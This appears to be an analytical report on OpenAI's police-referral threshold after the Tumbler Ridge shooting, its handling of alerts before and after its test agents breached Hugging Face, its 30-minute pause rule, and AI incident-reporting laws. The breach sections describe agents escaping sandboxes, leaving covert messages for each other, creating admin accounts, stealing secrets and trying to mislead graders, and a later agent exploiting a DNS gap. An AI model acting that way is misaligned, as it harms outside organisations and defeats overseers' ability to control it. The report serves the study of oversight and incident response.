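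Detection, the first review and the ban all worked in this case. The system flagged the account on a service with hundreds of millions of users, and reviewers read the conversations and took them seriously. The process failed at the referral step, which made this a missed event despite the alert, and a more sensitive classifier would not have helped with this account.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have saved anyone. British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. But the police already knew the household from several visits over mental-health concerns. A report from OpenAI would have given them new information about someone they had met, months before the attack, and they might have acted on it.

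### The second account

After the ban, the user opened another ChatGPT account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI already had a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but discovered this account only after the suspect's name became public. The company then gave the account to the police. The name was enough to find the account, which suggests that OpenAI held some identifying detail that its system had not matched.

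The failure mattered because OpenAI had not reported the first alert to the police. The only record of the danger was therefore the company's own, which was useful only if OpenAI could connect it to the new account. Without that link, a reviewer who came across the second account would have seen what looked like a first offence. The ban may even have made the user harder to follow, since it closed the one account that had a history.

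OpenAI did not answer a journalist who asked whether its systems ever flagged the second account, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). If they never flagged it, the detection step that worked in June 2025 failed later, and the remedy would be a better classifier. If they did flag it, a person or an automated process dismissed the alert without knowing about the ban, and the remedy would be better links between accounts.

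OpenAI may also have made it too easy for users to return after a deactivation. Harrison Dupré notes in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that the company's customer service had encouraged these users to open new accounts. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would improve its detection of repeat offenders, prioritizing those who pose the highest risk, and periodically review the thresholds that its automated systems use for violence.

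### The old criterion and the new one

In 2025 OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. But when the company explained why it had not alerted police about the suspect, it said it had found no credible and imminent planning. That is a narrower test than risk, because someone can be dangerous without describing a plan to a chatbot.

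The new criterion closes much of that gap. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) says the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Reviewers can find such a risk even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. According to the post, trained staff assess each flagged conversation in context, including patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case. A small share of cases goes on to a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the risk against "structured criteria", which the post does not list, and consult mental-health and behavioural experts on difficult cases.

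The new rule still contains the word "imminent", which does not easily fit the case that made it famous. The attack came nearly eight months after OpenAI banned the account in June 2025, so the violence was not imminent then in the ordinary sense. Yet O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today, so the company apparently now treats a danger with no known date as one that could be imminent. That reading is sensible, but it gives reviewers wide discretion, and two of them could disagree about the same account.

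A test based on target, means and timing would be easier to check, since an auditor can look for each item in the conversation, but a user could also game it more easily by leaving one out. The flexible rule removes that loophole but makes it harder for anyone outside the company to tell whether reviewers applied it properly.

O'Leary wrote in late February 2026 that OpenAI had revised its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer repeated questions about exactly when. If the new rule was in force before 10 February, it covered this user, but OpenAI had not applied it to the account already in its files. The letter mentions no review of accounts banned under the old rule. Lowering a threshold affects only new alerts unless someone reopens the old ones, and reopening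 old bans for violence would have been a small job compared with screening live traffic.

OpenAI's claim that it would refer the account to the police today is weak evidence for the new rule. The company made the claim after the attack, and any sufficiently low threshold would catch the one user known to have attacked. Judging the rule would require knowing how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 and what became of those users.

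### What a lower threshold does to the number of referrals

Before the attack, OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to a company post of 30 October cited in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). At that pace it would make at least 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many as before.

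An increase of that size is to be expected when violent talk is common and attacks are rare. People discuss violence with a chatbot because they are writing fiction, following the news, studying history or venting anger, and few of them will hurt anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's reviewers ban 50,000 users a year for violent content and that 20 of them will go on to attack someone. All the figures in the table are invented, but the totals in the first two rows are close to the reported rates before and after the change.

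| Rule for referral (invented example) | Future attackers referred, out of 20 | Other users referred | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, means and timing all stated | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Flexible judgment of risk | 12 | 800 | 1.5% |
| Every user banned for violence | 20 | 49,980 | 0.04% |

Moving from the first rule to the second means reporting seven more attackers to the police, along with 780 more people who would never have attacked anyone, or about 111 for each attacker. By the cost rule, the change is worthwhile if failing to report an attacker is at least 111 times as bad as reporting a harmless person. But the police may not stop an attack even when the attacker is reported. If they stop one in five, preventing one attack requires reporting about 560 harmless people, which many people would consider justified to prevent a killing.

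The third rule is much harder to defend. It finds the remaining eight attackers by reporting another 49,180 harmless people. At the same success rate, preventing each further attack would take about 31,000 needless reports. If every report took one officer one working day, the second rule would occupy about four officers for a year and the third more than 200. Because of alert fatigue, police would probably give some of the 20 real cases less attention than if they had received only 812 reports.

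These results depend on how well reviewers can tell attackers from other users, which nobody outside OpenAI knows. The same 812 referrals might include 12 future attackers or only one, so the number of referrals can't show whether the new threshold is at the right level.

### Pressure to report more

Canadian ministers and the victims' families thought the 2025 threshold far too high. Solomon summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa on 24 February, but ministers came away "disappointed", and Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened legislation. Even after O'Leary promised in a letter to provide a direct contact for Canadian police and do further work on the criteria, Solomon said he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out the commitments, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not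 alerting the police.

Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits in California accusing OpenAI of wrongful death, negligence, and aiding and abetting the shooting. By September there were dozens of claims. Weichel reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss many of them, arguing that the case belongs in British Columbia because many of the witnesses and records are there and the case involves the province's policing, mental-health care and gun laws. The province filed its own suit in San Francisco because, its attorney general said, OpenAI's decision not to report was made in the United States.

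The lawsuits could lower the threshold even without a new law. A large award to the families would make a missed attack very expensive for OpenAI. Someone the police visit for no good reason is less likely to sue and would probably win less. Lawyers who weigh those two risks would tell the company to report more, possibly much more than is best for the public.

OpenAI argued that a lower threshold would lead to over-enforcement, pointing to the distress that a young person and their family suffer when police arrive unannounced. According to Mint, staff from several departments met in the summer of 2025 to settle the criteria by reviewing about ten cases. Investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. The staff also discussed two teenagers. OpenAI had reported one, a student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting.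 Its leaders decided not to report the other, a teenager in Texas who had not committed any violence as far as employees knew.

The Texas case supports the high threshold and Tumbler Ridge counts against it, but both are weak evidence. If only one in 70 such users ever attacks anyone, a decision not to report will look correct 69 times in 70, however much harm the remaining user does. Still, the harm OpenAI described is real. Police who arrive expecting a gunman may frighten or injure someone who has done nothing, and a person in distress who fears such a visit may stop telling anyone about violent thoughts.

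The legal team may still have the final say. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports testimony by Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, to a British public inquiry into the 2024 murder of three girls in Southport. He reportedly said that experts on the legal team make the judgment calls and that the referral process had improved since Tumbler Ridge.

Some responses are milder than a police report and need less evidence, but part of the dispute comes from treating a report as the only alternative to silence. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI notifies parents if a linked teenage account breaks its rules on violence. In October 2026 the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which someone keeps fixating on hurting others. But notifying parents would not have covered an 18-year-old's ordinary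 account, and it could backfire where the parents are the intended victims.

### Transparency or a duty to report

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, opposed a lower reporting threshold and asked for disclosure instead. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he argues that Solomon should not have needed a meeting with executives to learn how OpenAI's policy worked. He would require companies to publish the standards they use to escalate a case beyond a ban, along with yearly totals of what they pass to the authorities. If the standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. He warns that a reporting duty for chatbots would presumably extend to email, text messages and documents stored online, and so to almost everything people write.

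Geist also thinks a company should answer for its process and whether it followed that process, rather than for the outcome. This standard would protect reviewers from being condemned in hindsight for a reasonable decision, but it works only if outsiders can examine the process. OpenAI has resisted several attempts to do so. It refused to give British Columbia the shooter's chat history. In October it went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner for documents related to the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

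Van Dort, in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, makes the opposite proposal, a legal duty to report. The paper explains that American and Canadian law let a company disclose a user's data in an emergency but don't require it to. The European Union's Digital Services Act does require large online platforms to inform the authorities promptly about content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety. Van Dort would adapt the American system for child sexual abuse material, in which companies must report what they find to a national clearinghouse that forwards it to the police. For threats of violence, companies would send flagged content to a tipline, and a body of experts would decide whether to involve the police.

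A tipline's main attraction is that it could combine evidence from different sources. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had the flagged account, the gaming platform Roblox had a violent simulation the shooter had made, and the police had a record of visits to the home. Each piece alone was ambiguous. Experts who saw all three would have been better placed to judge the danger than OpenAI's reviewers, however carefully they read the chats. An independent body would also apply the same standard to every company and would have no product to protect.

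But threats are harder for such a system to handle than images of abuse. A company can report an illegal image on sight because the image itself is what the law covers, but a violent conversation is only evidence of what someone may do later, and most people who write one will do nothing. If companies had to send every conversation their algorithms flagged, as Van Dort suggests, the experts would have to sort out all the false alarms. Fines for failing to report would encourage companies to send doubtful cases too, as banks do with suspicious transactions. The American law on abuse material doesn't require companies to search for it, and a similar law on threats would let a company reduce its obligations by looking less carefully.

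Van Dort concedes that a duty might not settle a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly imminent. A law that repeated OpenAI's old wording would not have changed the decision. A law could add an outside judgment in borderline cases, but only if companies send in cases they are unsure about as well as obvious ones.

### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's previous online safety bill, which lapsed in 2025, would not have helped. Geist (2026) notes in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* that it exempted private messages and, with one narrow exception, did not require companies to search for harmful content. The government had added these protections after critics attacked an earlier plan for encouraging surveillance and rapid reports to the police. Geist argues that a duty to detect dangerous chatbot users would bring that surveillance back. His objection is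 strongest against a duty to search. OpenAI already scans conversations and has people read the ones it flags, so a duty to report only what it already finds would increase disclosure to the police without increasing monitoring.

The government introduced Bill C-34 in 2026. It covers chatbots directly and would require their operators to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence, according to Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*. Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance* gives the maximum administrative penalty as $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The bill would not require operators to search for harmful content. It leaves key details to later regulations, so when a crisis protocol calls for contacting the police may depend on rules not yet written.

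Whether the bill even covers ChatGPT depends partly on interpretation. Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, an analysis by a Canadian law firm, finds that ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude meet four of the five parts of the definition. The fifth requires that people can use the system to simulate a lasting human-like relationship. The firm calls this part the least certain, though the wording is broad because it depends on what a system can do, not what its maker intended.

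The bill was still before Parliament in October 2026, when the justice minister tabled a statement on its effects on constitutional rights. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. A duty to report users would raise a stronger concern about unreasonable search than voluntary referral does, because the state would be compelling the disclosure. If the bill passes, setting up the new regulator will take about 18 months. Until then, OpenAI will remain largely free to choose its own threshold for Canadian users.

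### What the published figures can't answer

OpenAI says that its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", but it has given almost no detail about its figure of more than 200. As Rijo notes, the company has not said which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. It also did not say how many users or conversations the cases came from. The increase from the earlier figure of 15 to 30 a year could reflect the lower threshold, better detection, more users or more violent users. The earlier figure also comes from unnamed sources and may not count the same things.

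To support its claim, OpenAI linked to news reports on two cases. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His detention therefore began in June, so the referral came before the quarter that the 200 covers. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or what he was responding to. The case shows that a referral can lead to an arrest within weeks, but whether it prevented a murder is still in dispute.

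The company does publish other counts regularly. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation to the American clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* counts 10 emergency requests in the second half of 2025, one of which led to disclosure. Unlike referrals, these requests come from governments, which have to know about a person before they can ask. Such requests would not have helped in Tumbler Ridge, because the police didn't know there was anything to ask for.

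To judge the new threshold, an outsider would need to know how many cases reached the deeper investigation, what share of them OpenAI referred to the police, and what the police found in each referred case. The most important figure, and the hardest to get, is the number of users who hurt someone after OpenAI investigated them and did not report them. OpenAI learned about Tumbler Ridge from the news, and it would probably not hear of a less prominent attack unless the police told it. The police could also say which referrals wasted their time, but someone would have to collect their answers.

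None of these figures was public by early November 2026. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. In the announcement, OpenAI commits to sharing "relevant data" and anonymised examples, but not counts by country or the outcomes of referrals.

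## OpenAI's alerts before and after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This time OpenAI was monitoring software on its own research systems. It could read what the agents wrote and stop them at any time, and the privacy concerns that complicate police referrals hardly arose. Staff still received three warnings in the seven weeks before the breach, but each time the agents kept working or soon resumed.

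The agents that broke in were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. They worked in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to have no internet connection, and fetched software through an internal service called Artifactory. In May, agents in earlier training runs had begun leaving notes for each other in Artifactory. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the later damage, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

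### What staff saw and decided

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives enough dates and times to reconstruct most of the alert record.

| Date (2026) | What the signal measured | Who saw it | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent's use of the message board, and some disallowed internet access | An internal team | No stop on record |
| 27 June | A port sweep, in which a program tries many network entry points to find open ones | Security responders and on-call staff | The evaluation need not stop |
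| 5 July | An Artifactory outage, then signs of tampering | Incident responders | Rebuild the service; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July (the breach) | No alert on record | Nobody at OpenAI | Nothing |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related requests linked to Artifactory accounts | Security responders | Investigate, then stop the evaluation |

The signal in late May came from people who noticed something odd, and OpenAI has not explained how they interpreted it or whom they told. An agent had already broken the main condition of the experiment by reaching the internet from a sandbox that was supposed to have no access. A rule that any such access stops the run would have changed the outcome. A duty to tell the security team might have changed it too, because the team could have checked how many other agents were doing the same.

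On 27 June a security tool detected the port sweep. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. A day earlier, agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. If responders had checked the list of administrators, they would have seen two that no employee had set up, and the advice would probably have been different. Responders did not discover until 5 July that the agents had taken over Artifactory.

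They discovered it then because heavy traffic from the agents had brought Artifactory down. While restoring it, responders found an unauthorised account and altered settings. They opened a security incident, removed the shared credentials, blocked the route to administrator access and had a rebuilt service online about five and a half hours later. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' messages, so they repaired the software and restarted the evaluations with agents still inclined to look for a way out. Agents reached the internet again less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. On 6 July, before the evaluations resumed, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new service had failed. If OpenAI had required staff to explain any such attempts, as well as close known holes, before a restart, the evaluations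 might have stayed off.

No alert fired during the breach. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's own data was affected. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' role until a week after the attack.

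The alert that finally led to a full investigation came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of a machine underneath their sandbox. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two that it had already replaced after the break-in. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

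### Why the warnings changed so little

There are three plausible explanations. Staff may have assumed that a known cause was harmless, nobody may have connected the signals, or the company may have had no rule requiring a stop after an alert. Outsiders can test these explanations only against OpenAI's own account. According to Forlini, OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and all four signals fall outside those dates.

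In the decision of 27 June, staff seem to have mistaken a known cause for a harmless one. Tracing the alert to ExploitGym showed who was behind the sweep, but not whether the agents were allowed to sweep that network or use Artifactory as a stepping stone. Staff may have overlooked this because a cybersecurity test produces port sweeps and break-in attempts by design. This explanation is an inference, because the staff's reasons aren't public. It also fits late May less well, since disallowed internet access breaks the rules whatever its cause.

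A failure to combine the signals better explains the quick restart in July. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board seen in May or the stepping stone found in June, though colleagues did. Suppose, for illustration, that staff put the chance that a group of agents will break into an outside system at 2%, and that each of three independent warning signs is five times as likely to appear if the agents will break in as if they won't. One sign raises the chance to about 9%, two raise it to 34% and three to 72%. If a missed break-in is four times as bad as a needless stop, then under the cost rule, staff should stop the run at 20%. Three teams that each saw one sign would therefore let the run continue, even though any two signs together would be enough to stop it.

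But better communication might not have been enough. On 27 June the same responders found both the message board and the stepping stone, and the run still continued.

The lack of a rule is the only explanation that covers all three decisions. When the on-call staff gave advice on 27 June, they had to judge the question afresh, with no written condition requiring a stop for what they had found. OpenAI's remedies also support this explanation. The company already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and it is now adding a protocol for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. The protocol is to list which behaviours require escalation and specify who may pause a run or approve a restart. The behaviours OpenAI names are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and circumvention of other companies' security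 controls.

These would be listed-event triggers, and the first two would have applied in late May, before anyone had been harmed. OpenAI wrote the list after the breach, so it fits this breach well.

OpenAI conceded in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post OpenAI published the same day, uses "should" instead of "could". The stronger word is easier to defend because staff did not need to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to see that agents were using the internet without permission.

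### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new procedure starts with chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system checks a model's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to bypass security. The company now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training through rewards) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For models in the more capable Astra class, it also covers any other work with tools.

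When the monitor detects something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This second 30-minute period starts with the page, so up to an hour can pass between detection and the pause even if everyone meets the targets.

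The run continued on 27 June because nobody had shown that it needed to stop, but under the new rule it would stop unless somebody could show conclusively that the alert was false. If "conclusively" means with 99% certainty, the rule implies that a missed event is 99 times as bad as a needless pause. That ratio is reasonable when the pause wastes a few hours of computing and the missed event may be a break-in at another company.

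If staff had applied the rule to the 19 July alert and used both half-hours in full, they would have paused the runs by 13:03, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. An hour is also short compared with the nearly 13 hours that agents in the main attack on Hugging Face took to get from one compromised machine to administrator access across several clusters. But an hour's delay is too long to prevent every loss. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first extracting them.

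The rule's wording still allows the earlier mistake. OpenAI "expects" a pause rather than requires one, and it doesn't define "false positive". The 27 June alert was accurate because agents had swept the network, so responders who followed the rule literally could not have dismissed it. But responders who took "false positive" to mean "nothing to worry about" could have let the run continue, as they did at the time.

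Examples from OpenAI's monitoring of another internal model in July show how the two readings could differ. IT Brief UK reports that the model found many stuck processes on a machine and issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out and did nothing. In another case, the model noticed a missing resource and tried to connect to other machines, including some that belonged to other employees. A responder who asks whether the agent overstepped its task would pause it in both cases, while one who asks whether it did any damage might let both runs continue.

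A clearer rule would make staff decide separately whether the behaviour happened and whether someone authorised it in advance. An alert would count as false only if the behaviour did not happen. A responder who said the behaviour was authorised would have to cite the authorisation, and there was none on 27 June.

### What the rule costs when most alerts are false

How much time the rule wastes depends on how many grave alerts are false and how quickly staff can prove them false. Neither of OpenAI's August documents gives a false-alarm rate or a number of alerts. Suppose the monitor raises 200 false grave alerts for each real one, and each needless pause lasts six hours while staff finish investigating.

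| False alerts that staff can clear in 30 minutes (invented example) | Needless pauses per real event | Hours of paused work per real event |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 60 |
| 80% | 40 | 240 |
| 50% | 100 | 600 |

The same classifier costs ten times as much in the last row as in the first because staff take longer to establish what happened. Their speed depends on good logs, clear records of what each run is allowed to do, and people who know the experiment. Spending money on these reduces the cost of the rule without making the monitor less sensitive.

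Even 600 hours of paused training might be justified for a breach on the scale of the one at Hugging Face. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, or 336 hours, after the incident. That pause applied to more than one model, whereas each pause in the table stops a single run. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and acknowledged significant cost and delays to its research. But if the monitor raised 2,000 false alerts for each real one, and staff cleared 80% of them, the pauses would total 2,400 hours, and researchers would press for a higher alert threshold.

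The paged staff would also have to work for up to half an hour on each alert, at any time of day, so 200 false alerts would take each team involved up to 100 hours. Under OpenAI's rule, the run should in principle pause if a tired responder does nothing. Inattention therefore leads to the safer mistake, unlike in a hospital, where a tired doctor who ignores an alert leaves the patient untreated. This requires the pause to be automatic, and in August OpenAI was still building the system that would end an evaluation when nobody answered a page.

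A responder who is awake but tired may find it easier to call the alert false. Alert fatigue would then show up as quick dismissals instead of ignored alarms. The temptation is greatest for the research teams, because OpenAI includes them in the decision and a pause interrupts their experiment. A company could guard against this by having someone outside the project re-examine a random sample of dismissed alerts each month. If many turned out to be real, the 30-minute review would be providing less protection than it appeared to.

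The definition of a grave alert matters as much as the half-hour limit. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced the internal model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. A trigger based on the volume of all unauthorised messages would have missed that rise, while a trigger on any such message might have fired throughout the run. Grading by severity avoids both problems, provided that the monitor can distinguish a harmless note from the start of a shared attack. That was hard in May, because the first message on the board only asked whether another agent had a missing file.

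OpenAI is also building tools to halt work by type of task, agent or evaluation, so that a doubtful alert about one test does not have to stop all the others. With narrower pauses, a false alarm interrupts less work, so the company can set a lower threshold.

### Would today's monitors have raised the alarm in time?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In July, the company did not run its monitors on these evaluations, which were designed to draw out a model's most dangerous skills, though it had used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents.

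The timing makes the claim plausible. The agents first obtained internal secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July. A page sent more than a day before that would have come before they found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July. They had regained internet access more than three days before the breach and rebuilt their message board later the same day, so there was already plenty for a monitor to detect. Their intentions were also visible in their reasoning, where agents described their collective as a "swarm" and one reflected that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised. The agents tried to mislead the automated graders that scored their work, but OpenAI found that these attempts did not affect the logs its monitors read.

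Still, it is a retrospective claim by the company whose monitoring failed. For its investigation, OpenAI made its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour that occurred in this incident. It has not made clear how much of that improvement is in the system it now credits with an early warning. A monitor tested on the incident that helped to shape it may do better than it would on new ones. The Epic sepsis model performed much worse when outsiders tested it on new cases than its developer's own figures had suggested.

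OpenAI also did not publish how many other pages the monitor would have sent in the same week. A warning among five pages would have been hard to miss, but one among 500 might have sat in a queue. OpenAI's claim about its July monitoring is similarly incomplete. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said its new controls caught far more of the model's unwanted actions and missed only some of low severity, but a monitor that flagged everything would also catch far more.

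The 27 June alert reached the right people two weeks before the breach, and they correctly traced it to its source. A page on 9 or 10 July would therefore have helped only if the response had also differed from the one in June.

To test the claim fairly, OpenAI could fix the monitor's threshold and run it on logs from months not used to design it. Outsiders would plant incidents among the ordinary runs, and the company would report the share the monitor caught and the number of false alarms. The base rate of real incidents may be higher than people assumed before July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the weeks after the breach that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. A higher base rate would improve the monitor's precision, so OpenAI might be able to page staff more readily than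 it would have thought sensible in June.

### The 20 September incident

A real incident tested the procedure within a month. On 20 September, an agent in a training run had to identify a person from clues in a blog post and was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System (DNS), the service that turns website names into network addresses. It used the gap to send an outside chatbot a test question about the capital of France, then 18 more questions, most of them containing clues from its task.

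Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. This is better evidence for the monitors than the claim about July, because nobody could have tuned them to an incident that had not happened. It is a single success and doesn't measure false alarms, but it shows that the system can quickly catch an unfamiliar way of reaching the internet.

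The response was much slower. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that this failure led to confusion about whether the run should have been stopped at all. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. That was five times the limit in OpenAI's own rule, if the company counted the alert among the gravest. The alert was correct, so further checking would not have shown it to be a false alarm.

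The delay points to a weakness in combining an automatic stop with a human one. Each is supposed to back up the other, but staff who expect a machine to stop dangerous runs may assume a run isn't dangerous because it is still going. A run that continues after it should have stopped is a reason for alarm, so the rule could require staff to end it immediately and investigate the alert afterwards.

According to OpenAI, quoted in Business Standard, its safety case (the argument that the training was safe enough to run) assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. But detection protects outsiders only if someone then stops the model, and OpenAI's summary of the safety case did not mention how long that should take.

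After stopping the run, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its defences further. It also decided not to resume training that model, even though the training had already penalised the behaviour. The new burden of proof thus applied to restarting as well as stopping. In July the company had repaired a flaw and resumed testing within two days, but in September it had to look for flaws it didn't yet know about.

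OpenAI searched for other weaknesses by having teams of its own agents attack the research environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. If OpenAI had fixed only the DNS gap, it would have restarted training with those routes open. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the offline environments the company built in response. Training had resumed on 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

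OpenAI said the exercise also gave evidence about its existing protections, because it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. This doesn't rule out harder routes, which matters because the agents concerned have already chained together several previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring earlier in the year and had not verified the company's fixes.

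### Late detection and late notification

The 30-minute rule governs when OpenAI stops its agents but sets no deadline for telling anyone the agents may have harmed. A second case shows why notification needs its own deadline. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the American government's health insurance programme that mainly covers older people. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the government on 10 September.

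Detection was therefore delayed by one to three months, depending on the exact dates, and notification by 10 to 40 days. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first delay, because the second began when the company already had the information. Whatever the law required of OpenAI, the government could not check its own systems for damage until someone alerted it.

Nearly all of the delay in the Hugging Face case was in detection. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the breach to connect it to its own agents, and it told Hugging Face the same day. By then Hugging Face had already found the intrusion and announced it. To have a chance of protecting Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had to warn before 11 July that agents were loose on the internet.

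Some delay between discovery and notification is reasonable, because investigators need time to confirm which organisation an agent reached, and a hasty alert can make the wrong one spend a day searching for a breach that didn't happen. But a first notice can be brief and tentative. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials before it had established that its own agents were behind the attack, and Hugging Face's reply helped to confirm that they were. The affected organisation has some of the evidence, so waiting for certainty before contacting it can make it take longer to find out what happened.

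OpenAI's August plan covers notification only briefly. OpenAI promises to clarify who decides on notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but sets no time limit comparable to the 30 minutes for a pause. A limit would have to start when staff first have good reason to think an agent reached someone else's system. If it started when the investigation ended, the company could postpone the deadline by investigating for longer.

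Since July OpenAI has also been reviewing its agents' past activity, and The Straits Times reports that it has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. Reviewing old logs uncovers events long after they happened, which makes a company's average detection delay look worse. A developer that never reviewed its old logs would report fewer incidents and shorter delays. Outsiders should therefore judge how promptly a company reports by counting from the day it discovered the incident, and judge its monitoring separately by how long the discovery took.

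## Reporting laws for AI incidents, tested on ten cases

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set itself no deadline for warning anyone its agents might have harmed, but lawmakers have begun to set deadlines for reporting incidents to governments. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents, and the European Union has its own reporting rules. Under all of these rules, the developer decides whether an event meets the legal definition before it sends a report.

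### What developers must report, and how fast

*Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out the California duties, and the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets out the New York ones. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. General-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT fall under Article 55 instead, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains what that article requires. The last row of the table is a comparison from outside AI, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires European banks and other financial firms to report serious computer failures and attacks.

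| Rule | What the company must report | Recipient | Deadline | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A "critical safety incident" | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
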